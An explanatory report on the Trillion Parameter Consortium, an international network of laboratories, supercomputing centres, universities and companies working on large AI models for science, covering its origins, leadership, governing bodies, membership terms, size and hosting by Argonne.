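# The Trillion Parameter Consortium: Leadership, Governance, Membership and Funding

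## What is the Trillion Parameter Consortium, and how did it come to need a governing structure?

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC), formed in 2023, is an international network of national laboratories, supercomputing centres, universities and companies that work on large artificial intelligence (AI) models for science and engineering. In May 2026, *Accelerating AI for Science and Engineering At Scale* (Bernhardt, 2026) listed Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Tokyo, the chip maker NVIDIA and Sony's research arm among TPC's members. TPC brings its members' researchers together, but the members keep their own staff, computers and models.

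The name comes from the size of model the founders had in mind. A parameter is a number inside an AI model that training adjusts until the model performs well. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. An exascale computer can carry out at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations per second.

TPC's three stated objectives have hardly changed since 2023. BigDATAwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025) lists them as building an open community around very large AI models for research, helping participants find and start joint projects, and creating a worldwide network of expertise and resources. Charlie Catlett, TPC's executive director and a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, described the founders' shared goal as AI models that can serve as scientific assistants.

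It is less clear how far TPC itself intends to build such models. In an early TPC slide deck, *Generative AI for Science*, the organizers said they wanted to build the most powerful foundation models for science in the world. The launch announcement set a more modest goal, a community of researchers interested in creating such models. *Uniting Europe to shape the future of open AI*, from the European Union's research database CORDIS, returns to the larger ambition and gives TPC's aim as openly available language models that rival the largest private ones.

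### The argument for a consortium

Argonne issued the launch announcement on 10 November 2023, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models* (2023) reproduces it in full. According to the announcement, only the largest commercial AI systems were then approaching a trillion parameters, and training a model of that size would require months of dedicated time on an exascale computer. Argonne argued that such projects would therefore need large teams from many disciplines and institutions, and that TPC would help those teams cooperate.

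The estimate of months rests on a short calculation in the Trillion Parameter Consortium's early slides. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). For N parameters and D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

With a trillion parameters and about 6 trillion tokens, C is roughly 4 × 10^25 operations. The organizers assumed that Aurora, Argonne's exascale computer, could do 2 × 10^19 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI training. At that rate, training would take 2 million seconds, or a little over three weeks, which they called a month.

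This figure was optimistic. Foster (2024), in *AuroraGPT*, assumed that training would reach only about 40% of Aurora's measured speed, so the same run would take about seven weeks. The organizers also hoped to start with some 30 trillion tokens, five times as much data, which would require five times the computing. They expected one month of machine time to be spread over three or four calendar months, and thought that testing and improving the model might take another 30% of computing.

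The need for data is a better reason for many institutions to cooperate than the need for computing power. On these figures, one laboratory with one exascale computer could train the model alone if it gave up the machine for long enough. But the slides list planned collections for biology and medicine, for materials and chemistry, for physics and astronomy, and for climate and the environment, each of one to five trillion tokens. Every group that prepared data would also have to design tests of what the model had learned from it, which would require specialists in each field. The Trillion Parameter Consortium (2024) treated this work as equal in importance to computing power when it advertised a workshop in May of that year.

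The argument dates from 2023, and the part about size is out of date. *Trillion Parameter AI Serving Infrastructure for Scientific Discovery* (Hudson, Kamatar and colleagues, 2024) already cited a model with more than a trillion parameters, Huawei's PanGu-Σ. Such models have since become common among leading developers, and some are free to download, including Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Much of the change comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small share of the parameters, so the amount of computation depends on that share and not on the full count. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. TPC's organizers had left open whether their own model should use this design.

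Catlett, Gagliardi and colleagues (2025), in *Frontiers in Generative AI for HPC Science and Engineering*, still held that only a few organizations could train leading models from scratch, but added that better methods and data were cutting training costs dramatically and that smaller models were improving. They put more weight on the problem of measuring and improving how well models reason about science. A shortage of exascale computers does not explain that problem, and cheaper training does not solve it.

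### The launch and the founders

TPC began with a workshop at Argonne in August 2023, according to *ALCF Resources and Argonne Initiatives in AI for Science* (Martin, 2024). More than 130 people joined the kickoff meeting remotely. The early slides probably come from this workshop or soon after it. They mention Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and note that TPC still needs a website, which it had by November.

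Those slides contain most of the reasons the Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) would need to govern itself. Its organizers wanted a small executive committee, a larger steering committee, and policies on sharing and releasing work that many people had contributed to. They also wanted a formal procedure for testing any model associated with TPC before its release, partly because they expected outsiders to treat TPC as an example. And they saw that they had to distinguish more clearly between common work, such as preparing data, and members' own projects, such as Argonne's AuroraGPT. A group that only holds meetings can do without most of this, but these questions become hard to avoid once several institutions have put work into the same dataset or model.

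When TPC launched publicly, it had dozens of partners but had not yet settled how an organization joins or who decides. The University of Utah's Scientific Computing and Imaging (SCI) Institute posted the announcement as *TPC Announced with Founding Partners*, with a short introduction from TPC. In that post, the organizers said they expected to name more partners in the following weeks and months, "as we develop governance functions and membership processes".

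The announcement named 59 founding partners, each with a contact person. Shantenu Jha was the only person listed for two partners, Brookhaven and Rutgers University. The list varies slightly between sources. Foster's slides include a version bearing the launch date that adds the University of Toronto, and Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *European kick-off of the International Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC)* (2024) adds the National Energy Technology Laboratory, a US government laboratory. "Founding partner" seems to have meant an organization that joined at or near the start. The announcement did not give these partners a vote or a seat.

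Only three of the partners are founding organizations: Argonne, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and RIKEN. The launch announcement lists them alphabetically among the other partners, with no special rank. By March 2025, BigDATAwire was describing them as the three founding organizations, whose leaders form TPC's Executive Committee.

Argonne is a US national laboratory in Lemont, Illinois, near Chicago. UChicago Argonne, LLC manages it for the US Department of Energy (DOE). The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, describes Argonne as the country's first national laboratory. *Aurora* (2025), a paper by staff of Argonne and the computer makers Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, presents Aurora as the laboratory's first exascale machine. Argonne had a visible role in TPC from the beginning. It hosted the kickoff, issued the announcement and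 employed Catlett, whom the announcement listed as the contact for all of TPC.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) is Spain's national supercomputing centre. It runs the MareNostrum series of computers and does its own research in computing, the life sciences, earth sciences and engineering. RIKEN is a large Japanese public research institute that covers most of the natural sciences. Its Center for Computational Science in Kobe operates Fugaku, which was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022.

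### From workshops to conferences

TPC held a half-day workshop in Hamburg in May 2024 and then its European kickoff in Barcelona from 19 to 21 June. BSC organized the Barcelona meeting, which drew over 180 participants from 17 countries by Martin's count. The speakers at the opening session were Rick Stevens of Argonne, Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN and Mateo Valero of BSC. The three later made up the Executive Committee.

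Eight working groups met in Barcelona. Some dealt with AI technology, such as model architecture, hardware and data preparation. Others covered biology and drug research, healthcare, scientific software, or the training of new researchers. Another, led by people from Argonne, the University of Chicago and BSC, worked on testing models' skills, safety and trustworthiness. Even so, in October 2024 Martin still described TPC in his slides as "an informal, virtual consortium". It met mainly on the messaging service Slack, where over 1,000 people had joined channels on particular sciences and technical problems.

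In March 2025, BigDATAwire described a formal structure made up of an Executive Committee, a Planning and Strategy Team for the calendar and events, and a Technical Steering Group for the working groups. The article attributes this structure to TPC's growth from several dozen people to more than 1,200. This is close to TPC's own version of events, because BigDATAwire's publisher, Tabor Communications (2025), announced on the same day that it would help produce TPC's next conference. Growth is a plausible cause, but the early slides show that the organizers already wanted committees when TPC was small.

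That conference was TPC25, in San Jose, California, from 28 to 31 July 2025. Tabor billed it as TPC's first large-scale all-hands meeting, which explains why some accounts treat it as the first major event even though Barcelona came a year earlier. One panel included officials from DOE and the National Science Foundation and people from three companies. According to BigDATAwire's *Our Shared AI Future* (2025), Molly Presley of the data company Hammerspace complained there that genomics researchers, supercomputing centres and financial firms all describe their data differently, and that nobody knew who should set a common standard. She thought a community like TPC could probably set one.

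TPC scheduled its second large conference, TPC26, for 31 May to 3 June 2026 in Baltimore, Maryland, and the organizers expected about 500 people. The subject had moved considerably by then. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) listed talks by its staff on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) and on laboratories that run their own experiments. Foster's talk was titled "Scaling from Parameters to Processes". Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026) also announced a panel on cooperation between national and regional programmes, with speakers from DOE, the National Science Foundation and RIKEN.

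### Shared work and the members' own work

Between conferences, much of TPC's practical work happens at hackathons, where small teams build or improve something over a few days. AIwire's *Agentic AI Sets the Tone at TPC25's Hackathon and Tutorial Plenary Session* (2025) reported that teams at TPC25 were to meet in six sessions, with mentors from Argonne, Berkeley Lab and sponsoring companies, and draw on a common pool of computing credits from NVIDIA and Cerebras. The organizers expected every participant to share results with the group. LRZ's *Fall 2026 TPC Hackathon* invited researchers to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany to build first prototypes or adapt existing AI programs to other kinds of processors.

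The machines needed for large training runs belong to TPC's members or to the governments and companies behind them. BigDATAwire wrote that TPC has the computing capability to create its own foundation models, but its evidence was that member organizations manage nine of the ten fastest computers on the TOP500 list, a ranking of the world's supercomputers. Argonne National Laboratory's *Trillion Parameter Consortium* states more exactly that partners provide the exascale machines. NCSA (2023), the supercomputing centre of the University of Illinois, welcomed TPC's launch by promising a large role for DeltaAI, a system it was about to install. A centre that joins TPC can promise a machine but still runs it under its own rules. At Argonne, for example, researchers from any organization apply for computer time through proposals that other scientists review.

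The models, too, come from members' own projects. AuroraGPT is an Argonne-led effort with outside collaborators, and Foster planned a series of models for it, from 7 billion parameters up to a trillion. Its working groups are separate from TPC's. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the Swiss AI Initiative built the Apertus language models on Alps, the computer of the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The centre belongs to TPC, but Apertus was not a TPC project. Some large training runs on Aurora were also done outside TPC. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) reports training models of up to 220 billion parameters on about a tenth of the machine's processor tiles, and its acknowledgements thank Argonne for the access.

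In September 2025 TPC's leaders proposed to go further. They invited 50 to 60 people to a hackathon in Chicago and asked that only those willing to help lead a TPC-wide initiative attend (Trillion Parameter Consortium, 2025). *TPC Breakout Descriptions* (2025) lists six candidate initiatives, including a common store of scientific training data with shared computing, an open set of tests for scientific AI, and an open model as capable as the best available, which TPC would train with many partners' computers and data. These were still proposals, and the organizers were asking which institutions wanted to take part. The open model would be the hardest test of TPC's arrangements. Several centres would have to give up computing time for it under different national rules, and someone would have to decide what goes into the model and when it is safe to release. The organizers had put much the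 same questions on their slides in 2023.

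## Who leads the consortium, and how are decisions made?

In March 2025, TPC's leaders were its executive director, Charlie Catlett, and the three members of its Executive Committee, Rick Stevens, Satoshi Matsuoka and Mateo Valero. Each worked for a founding organization. Valero ran his, and Stevens and Matsuoka each ran a large part of theirs.

### The leaders and their aims

Stevens is Argonne's associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences, and a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. In the launch announcement that Brookhaven National Laboratory reproduced, he said that teams at Argonne and elsewhere had already begun to build models and prepare scientific data, and that TPC was meant to speed up this work. He wanted models that could answer questions within one science and also combine knowledge from several.

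Two years later, BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Preview* (2025) summarized the talk Stevens planned to give at the opening of that year's conference. He planned to argue that scientists must reorganize their work from end to end and decide which tasks still need a human expert. His argument drew on Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If laboratory work fills half of a project and AI cannot shorten it, then instant answers to everything else will at most double the project's speed.

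Catlett is a senior computer scientist at Argonne and the University of Chicago. In the 2000s he directed TeraGrid, which linked supercomputers at several American centres. He thinks the founders' goal of AI scientific assistants depends on measuring and improving how well models reason about science. In Tabor Communications' March 2025 press release, he also said that recent progress suggested artificial superintelligence was "on the horizon", and called the need to address its potential and risks together "more urgent than ever".

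He did not name the risks or propose anything TPC should do about them, and the release was meant to promote a conference. The conference programme, the Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Sessions*, focused mainly on the benefits. Catlett moderated a closing panel about the grand challenges that near-superintelligent systems might help solve, such as clean energy and the removal of nuclear weapons. A year later, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) listed Catlett for an informal TPC26 session devoted to safety and alignment in systems of AI agents, meaning how to keep such systems doing what people intend.

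Matsuoka directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science and earlier led development of the TSUBAME supercomputers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. His TPC25 talk was about what still keeps language models out of everyday scientific work. He discussed very large datasets and ways to combine neural networks with physics simulations, and planned to end with human oversight and tracing where data and results come from.

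Valero, a computer architect and the founding director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), has said less in public about TPC. When BSC announced the 2024 European meeting, he described the meeting as a chance to speed up the use of generative AI across the sciences. Fabrizio Gagliardi, BSC's representative at TPC, made the more detailed case, arguing that the cost of training models makes it necessary to share the effort.

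The evidence that they still hold these posts is uneven. The conference website, the Trillion Parameter Consortium's *TPC26*, lists Stevens and Matsuoka with the same titles in 2026. The last of these documents to state Valero's title outright is the BSC announcement of June 2024. The TPC25 programme gave Catlett's affiliation as TPC itself, while Argonne's 2026 list includes him among its own researchers with no TPC title. He was plainly still active, but no source confirms him as executive director after March 2025.

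### The three governing bodies

The fullest public account of TPC's structure is a March 2025 BigDATAwire article. According to the article, the Executive Committee consists of "the directors of the three founding organizations" and provides strategic guidance, shapes high-level policy and oversees organizational membership.

That description fits only Valero. Stevens heads one directorate of Argonne, under the laboratory's director, Paul Kearns. Camden (2026), in *Paul Kearns to Retire as Director of Argonne National Laboratory*, reported in July that Kearns will leave in 2027. Matsuoka heads one of RIKEN's research centres, under RIKEN's president.

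The wording would matter if committee seats go with jobs, because a literal reading would give Kearns a seat and then pass it to his successor. More probably, each founding organization has a seat filled by its most senior computing leader, in which case Kearns's retirement changes nothing. The launch announcement does little to settle the question. It names Ian Foster as Argonne's contact and Makoto Taiji as RIKEN's, lists Stevens under the University of Chicago, and doesn't mention Matsuoka.

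The Planning and Strategy Team advises on how TPC can best serve its community. It manages the calendar, suggests new working groups and helps organize conferences, hackathons and tutorials. Its members come from various organizations, which is meant to ensure international representation. The article doesn't name the members or give their number.

The Technical Steering Group sets goals for the working groups and evaluates their progress. It also looks for duplicated effort and plans events such as hackathons and workshops, so its work overlaps with the planning team's. The article gives no information about the group's members. The working group leaders would be natural members, but this is a guess.

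BigDATAwire does not place the executive director, Catlett, in any of these bodies, so it is unknown who appointed him or whom he reports to. This has some practical importance because someone has to handle applications and requests between meetings, and Catlett has been TPC's public contact since the launch. Executive directors usually run an organization day to day on behalf of its top committee, and TPC may work the same way.

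The consortium's structure is close to the plan in its early slides. The consortium formed the small executive committee, and the planning team and the technical group seem to have divided the work of the larger steering committee.

No published document gives any of the three bodies power over how members use their own staff or machines. In the launch announcement, the consortium promised only to coordinate projects "voluntarily". If the Technical Steering Group finds two laboratories preparing the same dataset, it can suggest that they combine their work, but either can carry on alone.

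### Admitting an organization, starting a working group

Organizations begin the admission process by applying. The TPC26 website encourages all organizations to apply, and slides Bernhardt presented in May 2026 describe membership as open to qualified organizations, with "no real membership recruitment campaign". The Executive Committee oversees organizational membership, so it becomes involved at some point after an organization applies.

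The steps in between are undocumented. "Oversee" could mean that the three members consider every application, or that they set the rules and Catlett applies them. If they vote, two votes might be enough, or the committee might require unanimity so that no founding organization has to accept a partner it objects to. There also seems to be no published way to appeal a refusal or expel a member. The organizers were still developing membership processes when the SCI Institute made its announcement, and public descriptions of the consortium have not since included them.

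Much of the process of starting a working group takes place at conferences. The TPC25 programme included sessions for existing working groups, sessions for "prospective" ones, and birds-of-a-feather meetings, which are informal gatherings around a shared interest. There were 30 slots in six rooms. Most lasted 90 minutes, with four to six short talks followed by a discussion, and anyone attending could propose a talk. BigDATAwire reported in its preview that the organizers expected several of the informal meetings to become full working groups. This lets someone with an idea find out whether enough people want to work on it before TPC commits to anything.

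Work on the electrical grid may have followed this route. One TPC25 session covered plans for a foundation model of the grid's distribution system. TPC26 had a session called "GridAI Model Team", for which Argonne National Laboratory listed its researcher Kibaek Kim. Two of his colleagues gave talks on power grids in the same time slot. The second session probably grew out of the first, though the programmes do not prove it.

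Data workflows had a breakout session in Barcelona in 2024. By 2025 the topic had become a three-session track called DWARF (Data Workflows, Agents, and Reasoning Frameworks). DWARF returned in 2026 with two of the same leaders, Foster and Robert Underwood of Argonne.

In both cases the programmes show that people kept meeting, but not who approved the group or whether it needed approval. The Planning and Strategy Team can suggest a new group, and the Technical Steering Group guides it once it exists. It is unclear which of them can reject a proposal, who appoints a group's leaders, or when an inactive group ceases to exist.

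TPC does not appear to publish minutes or voting records for any of the three bodies, or a procedure for settling disputes. It may have a charter or internal rules that it shares only with members. Most disagreements probably never reach a vote, because a member that dislikes a project can stay out of it. But staying out no longer helps once members share a dataset and one of them objects to its release.

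### Terms of office

BigDATAwire reported on 28 March 2025 that initial leadership terms last about 12 to 18 months, after which new members "may step in". The aim was to bring in new ideas and give emerging leaders some experience. The article doesn't say when the terms began. If they began the day it was published, they ended between late March and late September 2026. They may well have begun earlier, since the article describes the leadership structure as having already emerged. The first terms should therefore have ended by December 2026.

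There is no known announcement of new committee members or of second terms for the old ones. MCML's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium* (2026), a notice from a machine-learning centre in Munich, lists Stevens and Matsuoka on the opening panel of TPC26 in June, so both were prominent in TPC about 14 months after the article. This does not show that they were still on the Executive Committee, because keynote speakers need not be members and the conference website introduced them by their posts at Argonne and RIKEN. They could have been serving a second term, finishing their first, or no longer on the committee. Valero's absence from the keynote speakers is also weak evidence, since BSC could have sent someone else.

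Under the rule, new members "may" step in, so the same people can presumably stay. The committee's seats belong to three named institutions, so if Stevens stepped down, his replacement would presumably come from Argonne and the same organizations would hold power. Turnover could change more in the other two bodies, where seats are not reserved for the founders. But there is no published list of their members, so outsiders can't tell whether it has happened.

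### Working groups and workshops

Many more people lead TPC's technical work than sit on its committee. In 2023, Brookhaven announced that its researcher Shantenu Jha would co-lead a working group on model training and computing performance. Two other people connected with Brookhaven had roles from the beginning. Shinjae Yoo was working with the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory on a foundation model for nuclear fusion, and Lav Varshney was studying safety and governance.

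TPC also holds workshops at other conferences. The one at SC25, the large American supercomputing conference of November 2025, had five organizers: Catlett, Gagliardi, Valerie Taylor of Argonne, Laura Morselli of the Italian centre CINECA and Rio Yokota of the Institute of Science Tokyo. At the previous year's workshop, 13 of 33 submissions were chosen for presentation to an audience of nearly 200, so the organizers of such an event have some say over whose work the community hears about.

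None of the four organizers of the workshop at ISC 2026, a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, had organized the SC25 workshop. Emani (2026), in *Call for Submissions*, signed the invitation on behalf of the four and named Javier Aula-Blasco of BSC as the contact for questions. The change of organizers is the clearest sign of new leaders in TPC, although workshop organizers are volunteers with little formal power.

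The founding organizations also supply many of the organizers and session leaders. Three of the five SC25 organizers came from Argonne or BSC, as did at least two of the four in Hamburg, including Murali Emani of Argonne. Three of the four leaders of the DWARF track in 2025 were also from Argonne. Matsuoka, Foster and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of BSC, one from each founding organization, moderated the three plenary sessions with a named moderator that year.

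Argonne says its researchers helped plan TPC26, and its own list for the event has 34 entries, from short talks to whole sessions. According to Bernhardt's slides, the event would have 40 breakout sessions and more than 150 short talks, so most of the speakers must have come from outside Argonne.

Much of this is because voluntary work falls to people whose employers let them spend time on it, and Argonne has both a large computing staff and a stake in TPC's success. This does not mean that the three founding organizations, whose leaders form the Executive Committee, keep others out. Michigan's Karthik Duraisamy moderated a panel at TPC25, and the closing plenary session, billed as updates from "Key TPC Leaders", opened with Yokota. His institute, formerly the Tokyo Institute of Technology, was a founding partner in 2023 but is not one of the three.

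### What a light structure gains and costs

A small committee with few formal rules suited TPC's early work. The consortium grew from 150 to over 1,400 participants in its first 18 months, according to BigDATAwire, and could set up groups as people asked for them. Getting every national laboratory and company to agree on voting rights first might have taken most of that time. In slides about TPC, Bernhardt describes its communication as "organic, peer to peer". Its leaders also meet through other networks, which can make it easier to settle matters informally. Stevens and Matsuoka, for instance, both appear on a list published by ADAC, an international collaboration of supercomputing centres.

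Formal rules would also have had little to govern at first, because members kept control of their own money and computers, and most of TPC's decisions were about meetings. An organization that disagreed with the Executive Committee could ignore it and lose almost nothing.

Published criticism of TPC's leadership is hard to find, so the drawbacks described here come from analysis. Three institutions, one each from North America, Europe and Asia, hold every known seat on the committee that sets policy and oversees membership. This gives the committee a regional balance, but there is no published way for TPC's other members to choose or replace those three. Companies have no seat, which may protect TPC from its suppliers, but firms that contribute engineers and computing have to rely on informal influence.

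An EU funding call, CORDIS's *International Collaboration on AI Factories and HPC-AI*, sought a project to establish "EU-level representation in the governance of the TPC". A Spanish centre, BSC, already had one of the three seats, but the EU evidently did not regard it as representing Europe. According to CSC's *EuroTPC*, the Finnish supercomputing centre CSC leads the work on representation in the resulting project. How the project's views would reach the Executive Committee, and whether they would carry a vote, remains open.

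The gap would be most serious if TPC released a large model of its own. In 2023 the organizers wanted a formal procedure for testing and releasing models, but the published tasks of the three bodies include neither. The Executive Committee would probably handle both as high-level policy, with advice from the Technical Steering Group. But its members come from institutions that would supply much of the computing and might want the model released quickly. An outside reviewer, or a published rule about who can stop a release, would give TPC's other members some protection against that conflict of interest. Either would also give TPC a way to consider Catlett's warning about superintelligence when making decisions, beyond an informal conference session.

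## Who can join, and on what terms?

Any "qualified" laboratory, university or company in the world can apply to join TPC, but Bernhardt did not define "qualified". BigDATAwire added only that TPC takes members from academia, government and industry.

Existing members include LAION, a German non-profit that assembles open training data largely with volunteers, and Kotoba Technologies, a start-up that works on Japanese language and speech models. An applicant evidently needs neither a supercomputer nor a large staff. But almost all members build or study large models, or supply computers and software for them, and an organization that does none of this would probably have trouble getting in.

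### Published and unpublished terms

Bernhardt's slides refer applicants to TPC's website, where the application process may set out further conditions. The announcements, conference pages and slides that TPC and its partners have published elsewhere include no selection criteria, list of duties or membership fee, and no rules on intellectual property, shared data or withdrawal. A large fee seems unlikely, since a volunteer group like LAION could hardly pay one.

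The most serious of these gaps is the lack of rules on intellectual property. The organizers said in early workshop slides that they wanted a policy on shared work, but they have not published one. If a university cleans up a large collection of chemistry data and a company in TPC trains a commercial model on it, then without a written agreement the university can rely only on the licence it attached to the data.

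The closest thing to a published rule applies only to the TPC hackathon of September 2026, for which LRZ required every project to come with a licence. LRZ preferred permissive open-source licences, which let anyone reuse the code, even commercially, because they make it easier to pair a team with a mentor. The code still belongs to whoever wrote it.

At least one member seems to have left. Together AI, a company that trains and hosts open models, was a founding partner and was still on a June 2024 member list, but is not on Bernhardt's 2026 list. There is no known explanation. Leaving is probably easy, though it is unclear what would happen to data a departing member had contributed.

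No source describes different terms for laboratories, universities and companies. A university can be linked to TPC through one professor. When the University of Illinois posted the launch announcement, it called its professor Lav Varshney "a founding partner of TPC". A company can be linked through one division, such as Google Cloud or Sony Research. Bernhardt put most companies under the heading "Vendors", but listed Deep Forest Sciences, which makes AI software for drug discovery, among the American research institutions. The heading therefore seems to be a way of organizing the slide rather than a separate class of membership.

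### How Oak Ridge joined

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory in Tennessee, is the best-documented case of an organization joining. Its release, *ORNL joins consortium to tackle scientific AI's next great milestone* (2023), is dated 29 November 2023, and Ballard (2023) reported the news the same day in *ORNL joins global consortium focused on advancing trustworthy and reliable AI*. The laboratory had probably agreed to join by 10 November, when the launch announcement named it as a founding partner. Oak Ridge's release lists 43 other partners but omits RIKEN, one of the three founding organizations, perhaps because the laboratory was working from an early draft of the list.

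On 24 May 2024, Cooper (2024) reported in *ORNL Joins Trillion Parameter Consortium to Develop AI for Scientific Research* that the laboratory had made the announcement that Monday. The article covers the same points as the release from six months earlier, so Cooper may have seen a reposted copy.

Oak Ridge said that it ran Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, and had more than 300 researchers who use AI. It expected to be an important resource for TPC. It did not promise a particular amount of computing time, staff or money, or mention an application, a signed agreement or a fee. The organizers were still working out the joining process, so an organization that joins today may face more paperwork.

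The laboratory has contributed most visibly through Prasanna Balaprakash, the director of its AI Initiative and its contact in the launch announcement. By 2024, according to Martin, he was one of three leaders of TPC's work on model architecture and performance. The other two were from the Tokyo Institute of Technology and the Université de Montréal.

### Members and participants

TPC's members are organizations, but people can participate even if their employer has not joined. At the end of 2023, TPC's Slack had over 500 people from nearly 70 organizations, according to the SCI Institute page, while TPC had announced only 59 partners. Some of the extra organizations may have been about to join. But TPC25 also had speakers from Google DeepMind, the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse and the University of Tennessee, none of which was on the member list a year later.

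People on Slack do not have access to everything. Martin mentioned many private channels for project teams and described plans for invitation-only, hands-on work sessions about four times a year. The first day of the larger meetings would be for people already active in a joint project.

The clearest benefit of membership was access to the TPC26 hackathons, which Bernhardt's slides describe as being for "TPC members and invited guests". It is unclear whether "members" meant employees of member organizations or anyone who already took part in TPC. The hackathon at LRZ three months later had no stated membership condition. It was free, had 38 places, and accepted applications from academia and industry in any country. Applicants had to register with an official e-mail address to prove their affiliation, and the organizers chose among them.

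No published document gives members the right to vote or to use another member's computers. The main advantage of joining may be that a member organization's staff can more easily justify spending working hours on TPC.

In Europe, formal membership may come to matter even less. The EU call published by CORDIS was for a project that would support people from other European organizations whose help the project needed. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates the resulting project, EuroTPC, according to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a European funding body. The project's five partners plan to open a European TPC office and bring in start-ups, smaller firms and large companies. One of the five, the French firm NEOVIA Innovation, is not on TPC's member list.

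### Sponsorship levels that look like membership tiers

A slide near the end of Bernhardt's presentation lists "Academic, Corporate, Platinum, Foundation" close to the words "Join TPC". These appear to be categories of conference sponsorship rather than membership, because the slide advertises sponsorship and the next items are job fair tables, tutorials, evening events and lanyards.

The conference websites make it fairly clear that the slide's categories are sponsorship levels. The TPC26 site groups sponsors under headings that include Foundation, Platinum and Corporate, and *TPC25* used the same headings a year earlier. Both sites also list "Institutional" sponsors, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and RIKEN, which is probably the level labeled "Academic" on the slide. No source describes tiers of TPC membership.

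### Who is on the list

Bernhardt listed 42 organizations in the Americas, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 15 in Asia-Pacific and 18 vendors. That makes 89 entries, but the San Diego Supercomputer Center appears twice, once by itself and once with its university, which leaves 88. Other entries also overlap, because Bernhardt listed the University of Illinois separately from its National Center for Supercomputing Applications, and ETH Zürich separately from the Swiss supercomputing centre it runs.

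Every entry under the Americas is in the United States except the universities of Montréal and Toronto. These entries include 14 of the 17 DOE laboratories, and most of the others are universities or university-run computing centres. The European entries, by contrast, are mostly national computing centres and research institutes, and ETH Zürich is the only university. Their heading also names the Middle East and Africa, but none of the 14 entries under it is in either region.

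Six of the Asia-Pacific members are Australian, four are Japanese and three are from Singapore, with one each from New Zealand and South Korea. TPC has no members from China, India or Latin America, and has not explained why. Since it doesn't recruit members, the list may largely reflect the founders' existing contacts. China is probably a special case, because US restrictions on scientific cooperation would make it hard for the DOE laboratories to work with Chinese members.

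Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon's cloud business and Google Cloud belong to TPC, as does the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models along with their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are absent, and Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is not listed separately. Most of TPC's companies sell chips, computers or cloud services to laboratories, and several of the firms with the strongest models are not members. BigDATAwire noted that many companies treat their methods, data and finished models as trade secrets, which would give them a reason to avoid a group based on sharing.

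The June 2024 list in Martin's slides has 81 names, including 22 organizations that were not among the 59 founding partners. Of those 22, 18 are research institutions. The 2026 list adds only eight more: Purdue University, the University of Arizona and six companies (Google Cloud, Hammerspace, InspireSemi, Parallel Works, Quantinuum and Rebellions). On this evidence, most of the research institutions that wanted to join did so within the first eight months, and later growth came mainly from companies that could sell them products or services.

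The 2026 member list may have been out of date when Bernhardt showed it. The supercomputer rankings next to members' names match the TOP500 list of November 2024. They omit Germany's JUPITER, which entered the top ten in June 2025, although its owner, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, is a member. The list could also omit organizations that joined shortly before May 2026.

### How large is TPC?

Published counts of TPC's members and participants differ by more than growth alone can explain:

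| Date | Source | Organizations | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | SCI Institute | Nearly 70 | Over 500 on Slack |
| October 2024 | Martin | 81 members (June list) | Over 1,000 on Slack |
| March 2025 | BigDATAwire | 82 active members | Over 1,200 and over 1,400 |
| March 2025 | Tabor Communications | 82 active members; over 100 organizations | More than 1,400 |
| Before TPC26 | Trillion Parameter Consortium, event listing | 100 members | More than 1,700 |
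| May 2026 | Bernhardt | Over 100 organizations; 88 on the list | 2,000 |
| Around TPC26 | Argonne Leadership Computing Facility | More than 100 members | Over 800 active |

Tabor's press release lists 82 member organizations and also mentions participants "from over 100 organizations". Both figures can be right if the larger one includes the employers of people who take part as individuals. Bernhardt's "over 100" is worded the same way, so it need not conflict with Bernhardt's list of 88. But Argonne and the event listing both give about 100 *member* organizations. Either a dozen or so members are missing from Bernhardt's list, or someone mistook participants' employers for members. The TPC26 website doesn't settle this, because its figure of 82 is the same as the year before.

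The counts of people probably measure two different things. The early ones are explicitly counts of people on Slack, and the later totals of 1,400, 1,700 and 2,000 seem to continue the same series. Such totals tend to rise even when interest falls, because people who stop taking part seldom delete their accounts. BigDATAwire's two figures in one article may date from different months.

Argonne's "over 800 active participants" are probably the people who still attend meetings, post messages or work on projects, though Argonne did not define "active". If so, roughly 40% of the 2,000 were active in 2026, and the 800 figure is the better guide to how many people TPC can call on for shared work.

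## Who hosts the consortium and pays for its work?

Laboratories, universities and companies employ the people who do TPC's work, and there is no sign that TPC pays anyone a salary. In March 2025 BigDATAwire called TPC "an independent organization", probably meaning that no single company or government controls it, since the article was contrasting TPC with secretive AI companies. The description is fair in that sense, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that TPC has its own staff, offices and bank account.

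### Argonne as host

Argonne handles much of TPC's administration. It employs Catlett, TPC's executive director, and keeps a web page about TPC under Computing, Environment and Life Sciences, the directorate that Stevens heads. Participants in the Chicago hackathon of September 2025 registered through the same directorate's event site, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Hackathon* (2025) lists Catlett's affiliation as Argonne. Registration was free (Argonne National Laboratory, 2025), so someone other than the participants must have covered any costs.

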